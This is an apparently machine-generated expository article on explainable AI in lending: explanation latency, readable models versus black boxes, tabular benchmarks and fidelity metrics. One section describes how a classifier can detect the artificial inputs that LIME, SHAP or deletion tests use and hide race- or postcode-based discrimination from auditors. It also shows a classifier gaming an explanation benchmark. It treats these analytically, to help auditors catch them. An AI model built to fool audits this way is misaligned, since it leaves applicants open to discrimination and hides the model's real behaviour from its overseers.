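| Decision first, explanation on another machine | 2 ms | 10% | 16 ms for the decision |

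If the lender explains only refusals, it barely meets the deadline, and a small increase in applications would make it miss. A trained explainer leaves more time but may rank the reasons in the wrong order. The lender would probably do best to send the decision first and an exact explanation afterwards, because the shopper can wait another second for it. If it explains only refusals, the other machine will be busy just 18% of the time.

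An operator can choose a remedy for another system as follows:

1. Find out whether anyone can use the explanation before the decision takes effect. If not, send the decision first and explain it from the stored record. This will usually be necessary for deadlines below a millisecond. If a person must check an irreversible decision, extend the deadline instead.
2. Measure how much time remains for the explanation at the busiest hour, using the slowest 1% of requests.
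3. With a few milliseconds, try a gradient method for a neural network or TreeSHAP for a small tree model. With tens of milliseconds, an exact calculation may be possible if there are only a few inputs. With several seconds, use sampling and stop when the estimates are precise enough. With minutes or days, a solver may be practical.
4. If the suitable methods are too slow, consider a trained explainer, provided the model stays the same long enough to justify the training. Compare a random sample of its explanations with those of a slower method.
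5. If explanations are late only at busy times, add processors or limit the number of explanations per second, and put the rest in a queue for later.
6. Turn on any privacy protection and time the whole system again before relying on it.

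## Does a model that explains itself predict less well?

A deployer can avoid most of the delay by choosing a model whose explanation is part of its ordinary calculation. The usual objection is that such models predict less well. On tables of data, such as loan files, they are often only slightly less accurate than established black-box methods, but the gap with the best models of 2026 is larger. The loss of accuracy is harder to judge for images, because a model can regain accuracy in ways that make its explanation less true.

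### What each kind of model shows

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. According to *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012), the curves can take any shape, which makes these models more accurate than simple linear ones, and they are easy to read because they contain no interactions between inputs. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a newer version that builds the curves from many small decision trees and can add terms for selected pairs of inputs:

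$$s(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, $f_j$ is the curve for input $j$ and $f_{jk}$ is the term for a pair. To predict a probability, the model converts the sum $s(x)$ into one, as logistic regression does. To score an applicant, the program looks up her value on each curve. Those values already attribute the whole sum, so explaining the score only requires displaying them.

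A scoring system is simple enough to add up by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A computer chose the inputs and how many points each is worth. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance offence, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and a total of two points means a 73.1% risk of arrest.

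A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the program checks in order. One of Rudin's examples predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Four prior offences are therefore a sufficient reason to predict an arrest. The reason for predicting no arrest is longer, because it has to show that none of the three rules applies.

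At run time a rule list needs only a few comparisons, but finding a good one can take a lot of computing. The program that produced Rudin's example looks for the list with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, each extra rule must reduce the errors by at least one percentage point. The search for this list took under a minute. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods and found that a similar search for small decision trees took about 100 times as long as ordinary tree training.

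Concept bottleneck models are mainly for images and other inputs whose individual numbers mean little on their own. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes them as two functions in sequence. The first predicts human concepts from the input, $\hat c=g(x)$, and the second predicts the label from the concepts alone, $\hat y=f(\hat c)$. A skin-cancer model might first score a picture for "irregular border" and "several colours", then calculate the risk from those scores. The model computes the concept scores before it makes the prediction, so the explanation again takes almost no extra computation. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and rerun only the second function.

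### The case for using only readable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models. She calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. The extra factors also create opportunities for mistakes. If people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

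She also argues that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and trying again.

Rudin's best-known claim is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. This is convincing for a simple model that imitates a complicated one, but less so for an explanation of one decision, such as the loan applicant's counterfactual, which can be true without being complete. Rudin objects that counterfactuals don't help someone combine the score with facts outside the database, such as how serious a crime was. A loan officer who knows that the applicant has just started a better job would face the same problem.

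*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab et al., 2026) tested post-hoc methods on an EBM, where the true importance of each input is known. KernelSHAP with 500 samples ranked about 93% of input pairs in the same order as the EBM. LIME matched the EBM on about 81% and did not improve with more samples. Some of the disagreement may arise because the methods define importance differently, but a readable model can be explained without them.

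Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

Others argue that some tasks need a stronger model. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) reports that many practitioners are reluctant to give up the accuracy of black boxes and prefer to explain the predictions afterwards. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, agrees with Rudin that complex models aren't always more accurate, but says the trade-off can be real when the relationship is complex and there is enough varied data to learn it. Rudin accepts that some applications might require a complete black box, though she hadn't yet found such an application. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how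 often the gap in accuracy is large enough to matter.

### The measured gap on tables of data

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, training 68,500 models. It concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. Interpretable models therefore don't always predict less well, but a lender still needs to know how much accuracy it might lose by using one.

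A larger benchmark gives sizes. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks. They rank models by Elo, the rating system used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets. Elo shows how often a model wins but not by how much. A second measure, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines, fills that gap:

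$$\text{improvability}=\frac{\text{model's error}-\text{best model's error}}{\text{model's error}}\times 100\%$$

The table's figures come from the October 2026 leaderboard and are averages over all 51 datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces all 99 of the leaderboard's entries.

| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Readable | 988 | 33.8% |
| EBM | Readable | 1,254 | 20.6% |
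| TabICL | Foundation model from 2025 | 1,303 | 19.1% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model, first on the leaderboard | 1,957 | 4.4% |

Boosted trees add up the predictions of many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. It takes the lender's past cases as part of its input and predicts the new case without further training.

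LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, but with errors only about 4% smaller. Kumo-Tabular would beat the EBM on about 98%, with errors about 17% smaller. These percentages are rough because they come from averages over very different datasets. As an illustration, if an EBM had an AUROC of 0.80, meaning an 80% chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, LightGBM would have about 0.81 and Kumo-Tabular about 0.83.

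Predictive performance differs more among readable models than between an EBM and boosted trees, so a study that uses a linear model to represent all readable models will exaggerate the loss from choosing a readable one. Billa and colleagues compared only readable models, on 216 datasets, and also found EBMs ahead. The EBMs' lead was clear when the task was to predict a number but slight in yes-or-no classification, where most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

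The benchmark probably overstates slightly how well a readable EBM predicts. Erickson and colleagues by default combine models trained on eight different splits of the data, and the EBM in the table also combines several settings. If the program averages the models' probabilities, the result is no longer a single sum that someone can read from a set of curves.

On one large medical task, there was almost no gap. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used a survey of 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. The EBM had an AUROC of 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, 0.8440 for TabICL and 0.8405 for logistic regression. The choice of inputs mattered much more. Removing two inputs that are often consequences of heart disease (a diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and a chest scan) reduced every model's AUROC by about 0.05.

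The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 1,153.8 seconds on a graphics processor, or about 13 milliseconds per person. A post-hoc explanation that calls TabICL 2,000 times would take about 26 seconds at that rate.

This result doesn't show that EBMs match the newest foundation models. TabICL is only 49 Elo points above the EBM on the leaderboard, so a near-tie between them is unsurprising, and the survey study did not include Kumo-Tabular. *TabTune* (2025) had already reported that foundation models typically beat boosted trees by 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy.

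Foundation models may have a smaller advantage when the future differs from the past. Cheng and colleagues also give results for BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes tests on later periods and on new groups. TabFM, one such model, would beat LightGBM on about 89% of TabArena's datasets but only 67% of BeyondArena's. BeyondArena also has more very large datasets, so changes over time may not fully account for the difference. The difference still matters to lenders, because they always use their models on later applicants.

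The kind of data also affects how much accuracy an additive model loses. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says the loss is greatest where the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. A systematic review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, although their advantage had narrowed over time.

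### Images and text

An additive model that gave each pixel of an image its own curve would be useless, because the same pixel can show a tumour in one scan and healthy tissue in the next. Concept bottlenecks solve this by giving the model meaningful inputs, but people have to choose the concepts. If doctors list ten signs of skin cancer and an eleventh matters, a strict bottleneck discards it. Some designs therefore add a bypass that sends other information from the image straight to the final prediction. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that making such models rely on the concepts alone can substantially reduce their performance. The concepts don't explain the accuracy that comes from the bypass.

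High accuracy doesn't prove that a model's concepts explain its decisions either. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers images that a network has converted into lists of $d$ numbers, with the classes easy to separate. It proves that random, meaningless concepts will probably keep the classes separable once the number of concepts is roughly proportional to $d$. A model with hundreds of concepts might therefore be as accurate as a black box even if its concept names explain nothing. The paper's design splits the decision into a tree of smaller ones, each with its own small set of concepts, which makes random concepts much less likely to separate the classes.

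A linear model of text can give each word a readable weight, but it misses word order and context, so "good" has the same weight in "not good" as it does on its own. Adding terms for phrases helps but makes the list of weights much longer. None of the benchmark figures above is for text, so they don't show how much accuracy a readable text model would lose.

### How a readable model can mislead

Correlated inputs make even exact numbers hard to interpret. If a lender's model includes both missed payments and a credit agency's rating based partly on them, training may put most of the weight on either one. If most of it goes to the rating, an applicant could see a small number beside "missed payments" even though they had also lowered her rating. The explanation would be faithful to the model, but she would underestimate how much her payment record mattered.

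Correlation also limits what someone can fix by deleting an input. In the heart study, the EBM's detection rate for past heart attacks was on average 12.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Bin Tareaf and colleagues deleted every term that involved sex, but a gap of 4.3 points remained because other inputs carried related information. Adjusting the constant for each sex as well reduced the gap to 1.0 point. Setting separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well for a black-box model, so readability helped people see the problem but wasn't necessary for correcting it.

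A model's size also limits how well people can understand it. Rudin cites the estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. An EBM with 20 inputs and a term for every pair would have 210 terms. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six levels because deeper ones would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. The reason for a single decision can still be short in a large tree, since each case follows only one path, but this is much less useful to an auditor who needs to understand the whole tree.

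Concept models have a less visible fault called concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose the skin model gives "irregular border" a score of 0.71 for pictures from one hospital and 0.74 for similar pictures from another. A doctor would read both as "probably irregular". But if the second hospital treats more cancer patients, the final calculation can use the 0.03 difference to raise the estimated risk. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

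Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. If the doctor corrects 0.71 to 1, the final calculation loses the hidden information and may give a worse answer. Rounding each score to yes or no helps, but weaker leakage remains, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). One reason is that the answers can form a code together, and 20 concepts allow about a million patterns.

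Researchers measure leakage as the extra information that a concept's predicted value gives about the label, beyond what its true value gives. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.108 for ProbCBM, a version that represents uncertainty about each concept. Another design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so those concepts leak little but also don't explain the prediction. A low leakage score is therefore useful only if the prediction depends on the concepts.

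### The lender's choice

Lenders have faced this choice in credit scoring for years. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes them moving from logistic regression to tree ensembles, which predict better but are harder to interpret.

If the lender replaced its model with an EBM or a scoring system, every decision would come with an exact attribution for almost no extra computation. The lender could reproduce it later from the inputs and the model version, with no sampling or random seed. The lender could also name the principal reasons for an American notice more easily. However, a purely additive model could not represent the present model's interactions between inputs. An EBM with pair terms could represent most of them, but income would then appear in several terms, and the lender would need a rule for combining them.

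With a readable model, the lender would still have to explain why missed payments are a fair reason to refuse someone and say what would have changed the result, although the applicant could work out the latter from a published scorecard. The lender's present model has only three inputs, so the lender can already explain it exactly by filling in eight rows. A readable model would help much more if the lender used hundreds of inputs and could keep that model small.

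The lender would also give up some secrecy. Each explanation from an additive model reveals one point on every curve, so a competitor who collected enough of them could reconstruct the formula. Applicants might also learn to game it. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should be safe to reveal, because applicants should have to become better borrowers to raise it.

Any loss of accuracy also affects applicants, since a weaker model may refuse more people who would have repaid. Benchmark averages don't show how much accuracy a particular lender would lose. The lender could train an EBM and a stronger model on older applications and compare them on newer ones, much as Rudin's weaker rule would require. But it only knows whether people repaid if it lent to them, so even this test would miss applicants it refused who would have repaid.

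## How is the fidelity of an explanation measured?

A lender that keeps using a model nobody can interpret has to check whether the explanations it gives describe what the model did. Researchers have invented hundreds of tests for this but apply them unevenly. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI, which found that only 5% explicitly focused on evaluating the methods in any depth. The tests also measure different things, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

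### Why there is no correct answer to compare with

A lender can measure a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what borrowers went on to do. It can't check an explanation of the model in the same way, because there is no record of which inputs influenced its predictions. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which inputs were important wouldn't need a method for estimating their importance.

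Human judgement is a poor measure of an explanation's fidelity. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a model that recognises cows by the grass around them. An explanation that highlights the grass would be faithful, but a person who expected it to highlight the cow would mark it wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) adds that someone who sees an odd heatmap can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

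Even full access to the model may not settle how much an input contributed to a decision. The lender knows all eight scores in the loan table, yet income still accounts for 0.10, 0.12 or 0.15 of the fall, or 0.115 on average. Each figure is correct under a different definition of income's contribution. A fidelity test therefore needs a definite claim to check, such as "resetting this input will change the score most".

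### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests of an explanation's ranking. The deletion test replaces the inputs with neutral values, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's support for its decision after each step. If $s$ is that support and $x^{(k)}$ is the case after $k$ replacements, the result is the average height of the curve:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s(x^{(k-1)})+s(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

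In the deletion test, a low value is good because it means the model's support for its answer fell quickly. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes a picture of an albatross with a value of 0.27, which roughly means that a program must delete 27% of the pixels before the model no longer recognizes the bird at all. The insertion test starts from a neutral case and adds the real inputs back in the same order, so a high value is good.

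In the loan case, deleting an input means resetting it to its average value. Because the model refused the loan, deleting inputs in the order given by a good ranking should raise the score quickly, so a higher average score is better here.

| Order of resetting | Score at each step | Average height |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, income, debt | 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.467 |
| Income, missed payments, debt | 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.467 |
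| Missed payments, debt, income | 0.30, 0.40, 0.48, 0.60 | 0.443 |
| Income, debt, missed payments | 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.433 |
| Debt, missed payments, income | 0.30, 0.35, 0.48, 0.60 | 0.427 |
| Debt, income, missed payments | 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.417 |

The two best orders leave debt until last, which agrees with the Shapley values. But their curves are identical, because resetting either missed payments or income raises the score to 0.40. The deletion test therefore can't show which of them should come first in the applicant's letter.

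Insertion breaks the tie because the score falls faster when missed payments are added first. Starting from the average applicant, adding her missed payments first gives 0.60, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30, while adding her income first gives 0.60, 0.48, 0.35 and 0.30. With 20 inputs, each curve takes at most 19 new model calls if the lender has stored the scores at both ends, or 38 milliseconds at 2 milliseconds a call.

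Some explanations only select the important inputs, without ranking them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for selections of words in a text. If $R$ is the selection, $x\setminus R$ is the text without it and $x^R$ is the selection alone, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^R).$$

A faithful selection should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it takes away the model's support for the decision. It should have low sufficiency (despite the name), because keeping it alone preserves that support. If support for the refusal is 1 minus the loan score, selecting missed payments gives a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.15, while selecting income gives 0.10 and 0.18. Selecting both improves the results to 0.25 and 0.05. Larger selections have an advantage, so only selections of the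 same size can be compared fairly.

### Infidelity and stability

Infidelity tests the attribution numbers themselves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $I$ is a change to the input and $\phi$ is the explanation. For the loan, this amounts to resetting some inputs, adding up their attributions and comparing the total with the actual change in the score. The square root of the average gives the typical error.

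The result depends on which resets the lender tries. The table compares the Shapley values with a simpler explanation in which each input's score is the effect of resetting that input alone (−0.10 for income, −0.05 for debt and −0.10 for missed payments).

| Resets in the test | Typical error, Shapley values | Typical error, single effects |
|---|---|---|
| One input at a time | 0.020 | 0 |
| All seven possible resets | 0.015 | 0.029 |

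The simpler explanation is better if the applicant wants to know what one change would do, while Shapley values are better if inputs may change together. Yeh and colleagues proved that Shapley values have the lowest possible infidelity when the test weights the resets as KernelSHAP does. A lender that used this version of the test to choose between SHAP and another method would have decided the result in SHAP's favor in advance.

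Stability is a separate property. Yeh and colleagues measure it by the largest change in the explanation $\Phi$ within a small distance $r$ of the case:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|$$

Applicants with almost the same income should usually get almost the same reasons. But a constant explanation, like Dehghani and colleagues' single-value heatmap, gets a perfect stability score and reveals almost nothing about the model. An explanation should also change sharply where the model does, for instance at a split in a decision tree. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging explanations over a small neighbourhood usually made them more stable and lowered their infidelity, so stability and fidelity don't always conflict.

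Stability is slow to check because every neighbouring case needs its own explanation. With 20 inputs and 100 sampled orders, each explanation takes 1,902 model calls, so explaining fifty neighbours would take just over three minutes.

### Retraining after removal

Deletion is a flawed test because it lowers a network's accuracy partly by showing it pictures unlike any in its training data. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs, a classification network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on similarly damaged pictures reached 63.53%, so lost information accounted for only a smaller part of the fall.

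ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a test by Hooker and colleagues, removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest from every image and trains a new network on the modified images. The explanation passes if accuracy falls further than it does after random removal. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that passes back only positive values) did no better than random. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. The team needed 540 modified datasets for the experiments and repeated each training run five times.

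However, the new network isn't the one whose decisions needed explaining. If a lender removed missed payments from the inputs but kept a correlated one, such as a credit agency's rating, accuracy might hardly fall after retraining even if the old model relied heavily on missed payments. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant inputs and recommend testing several levels of removal.

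*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested the remove-and-retrain (ROAR) score by blurring attribution maps without consulting the model, which can't add any information about the model. One type of blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 76. The likely reason is that blurring the maps makes ROAR remove solid patches, which damages a picture more than removing scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained model reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were removed at random, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same size was removed. An explanation can therefore rise in a ROAR ranking because of the shape of the area it highlights.

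### Randomised models

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, introduced a test that needs less computation. Researchers replace the model's trained weights with random numbers, explain the same case again and compare the two explanations. For $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so an explanation based on the gradient changes with the weights. A method whose output barely changes can't be describing what the model learned. A companion test retrains the model on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation failed the random-weights test. According to Sarpong and Commey, this is the most discussed finding from the work.

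The result of a randomisation test can depend on how the tester measures similarity. *qZACH-ViT*, a study of a medical image model, reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the model's built-in maps before and after randomisation, where 1 means the same pattern. This high similarity suggests that the map fails the test, but the top tenth of image patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a similar conflict for a method called SplitLRP. After a network's last layers were randomised, the maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but their similarity in visual structure fell to between 0.45 and 0.56.

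The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. A tester should therefore use images where the right and wrong models are expected to rely on different regions, and report more than one measure of similarity. Even then, passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method can depend on the weights and still describe them badly.

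### Data with known causes

A developer can also create data in which the true causes are known. Hooker and colleagues generated cases with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. When they removed inputs in ranked order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

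Comparing an explanation with a known correct answer is the most common approach in Dembinsky and colleagues' review, with 119 supporting references. Many of these tests use human annotations as the correct answer, which measures plausibility rather than fidelity unless the model uses the same evidence as the annotators. Synthetic data has a similar problem, because a model may learn a shortcut that its developer didn't intend. Testing explanations on a readable model avoids both problems, since the developer can see what the model uses. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared KernelSHAP and LIME with an explainable boosting machine in this way. However, good results on a readable model may not carry over to a neural network.

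### The spread of metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that introduced automatic tests of explanations and combined the tests into 41 groups. Eighteen groups measure fidelity directly and three measure it partly. The next largest category, plausibility, has 12. The table sorts all 41 groups by what a tester needs to run them.

| What the test needs | Groups | Possible on a live decision? |
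|---|---|---|
| The explanation and the input | 13 | Yes |
| The model's outputs or internal values | 13 | Yes |
| Changed inputs | 7 | Yes |
| A retrained or altered model | 6 | No |
| Special data or a model with a known answer | 2 | No |

"Yes" means that the test examines the deployed model and the specific explanation, though some versions may still be too slow. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good result. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest using several and comparing each score with that of a random explanation. This shows whether the method beats guessing, but a lender would still have to decide how large the margin should be.

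Average fidelity can be high even when the explanations for some people are poor. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports significant differences in fidelity by race and gender, so a lender should measure fidelity for each group as well as for all applicants.

### Artificial inputs and models built to deceive

Most fidelity tests and many explanation methods run the model on cases that never occurred. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that adding an oval piece of a photograph to a plain background could make a model classify the image as a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred picture. In the deletion test, they replace the removed parts with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. Both choices are reasonable, but they affect the scores.

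Someone can also exploit these artificial cases to raise a fidelity score. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a program to a text classifier to detect the shortened texts used in testing, so that the model gave low support to any text with words missing. On one dataset, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, although the explanations were no better and the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

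Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used the same weakness to hide discrimination. Their system detected whether each case was real or artificial. It sent real cases to a model that decided by race or gender alone, and artificial ones to a harmless model. LIME and SHAP rely mostly on artificial cases, so they often ranked the harmless model's inputs as the most important.

Suppose a lender's program could detect artificial inputs and scored them by income, but refused real applicants by postcode. The Shapley values would still add up to the drop in score, yet SHAP could be misled, as could a deletion test, because both run the program on artificial inputs. Filling in missing values with realistic combinations makes artificial inputs harder to detect. An auditor has a better chance of finding the problem by comparing real applicants who differ in little except their postcode,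 or by inspecting the deployed program.

### When metrics and methods disagree

Honest tests can also give opposite answers. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a refused applicant whose short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to a risk score, but only in combination. A past delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The lender wants to name two reasons. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency favour different pairs:

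| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Credit history and delinquency | 7 | 6.5 |

Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so the lender would name delinquency and inquiries. If the entry for credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either named factor. Ranking factors by the effect of a single correction wouldn't always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking assigns no effect to either factor.

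Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight fidelity metrics in a common form and found that the metrics differ in which cases they compare, what they count as a good response and how they combine the results. They conclude that the metrics check different claims, so two metrics can disagree without either being faulty. A lender should choose the metric that tests the claim made in its letter.

American refusal notices must still be accurate, although the CFPB withdrew its two circulars on complex models in 2025. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, so it makes sense to compare her with someone who only just qualified. How to rank factors that affect the decision jointly remains an open question, because a notice is meant both to identify the main reasons and to help people correct errors. A lender could reasonably run a separate test for each purpose.

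Explanation methods also disagree with each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often conflicted, and that data scientists tended to resolve the conflicts by ad hoc rules. One such rule, choosing the most familiar method, gives no information about the model. It would be better to check first whether the methods are meant to measure the same thing. If two methods are both meant to identify the input whose correction would raise the score most, the lender can correct each method's input separately, run the model and compare the scores.

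### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that common attribution methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing for inferring how a model responds to small changes near a case. This holds if the model could be any of a rich family of functions, such as neural networks. The result applies to methods that are both complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference in score, and linear, meaning that the explanation of two models added together is the sum of their explanations.

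The loan table shows how this can happen. With a single baseline, the Shapley values depend only on the table's eight scores. Two models could share those scores, and therefore the same attribution of −0.115 to income, yet an increase in the applicant's income from €21,000 to €22,000 could raise her score in one model and lower it in the other. The attribution correctly divides the 0.30 in both cases, but it doesn't show how an extra €1,000 would affect her score.

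That question takes one model call to answer directly. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise found that, for a precisely defined task, running the model repeatedly can do better than a complicated attribution method. The theorems are therefore a strong argument against using attributions as general-purpose advice, but a weaker one against using them to report how a method divided a particular difference.

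### A faithful explanation of a wrong decision

An explanation can also describe a model perfectly when the model is wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that popular explanation methods can't show that a particular decision was mistaken, even if a loan applicant has sound intuitions about how lending should work.

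Explanations of a refused loan application can reveal three kinds of conflict. A counterfactual might show that an almost identical applicant got a loan. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. Anchors might give a reason for refusal that contradicts a good reason for approval. In each case, the model is wrong about this applicant or similar ones, but the refusal itself may be correct. For example, the mistake may have been approving the almost identical applicant.

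For LIME, even this limited conclusion requires a good local fit, meaning a small average squared gap between the model and LIME's simple formula on random cases near the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on how the program draws those cases, if this gap is smaller than the variation a coefficient accounts for, the wrong sign on that coefficient shows that the model has an error nearby. In the equally weighted LIME fit to the loan table, the gap is about 0.00012, and the debt coefficient accounts for 0.00083. If a coefficient of the same size had unexpectedly shown debt raising the score, the applicant could have inferred that the model was inaccurate somewhere among those cases.

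Most models make errors somewhere, so this is weak evidence for overturning a refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues propose three stronger kinds:

- **Conflicting models:** equally good models disagree about the applicant.
- **Incorrect data:** the decision would change if the lender corrected her record.
- **Overruling evidence:** she can supply relevant facts that the model doesn't use.

Suppose a lender trains 20 equally good models with different design choices and random seeds, and 7 approve an applicant while 13 refuse her. Whichever decision is correct given her data, at least 7 models are wrong, so a model picked at random from the group has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her. If all 20 refuse, the lower limit is zero, but the refusal could still be wrong because the models may share a mistake. The lender would need to train a new group for this check, because its existing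 20 versions come from resampled data and so test something slightly different.

Incorrect data is decisive only if correcting it changes the decision. For the refused applicant, correcting her missed payments alone would not change the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) finds counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation, and proposes letting people test a limited number of their own changes instead. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access. Each test takes one model call, but the lender has to limit the number of tests to protect its model.

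This argument applies only to overturning a single decision. An error in a nearby case could still justify a human review, and an auditor who finds the same conflict around hundreds of applicants has good reason to investigate the model.

### Tests before release and checks on each decision

Tests that use retraining, randomised weights or synthetic data belong before release. They assess a method in general, and the lender should repeat them when it changes the model or the method. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes explanation consistency in a wider set of tests for medical AI. It checks whether SHAP names the same top three inputs and how long the whole system takes. It gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, with confidence intervals, which is more useful to a deployer than a score with no threshold. But consistency is only part of fidelity, so passing this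 check can't replace the other tests.

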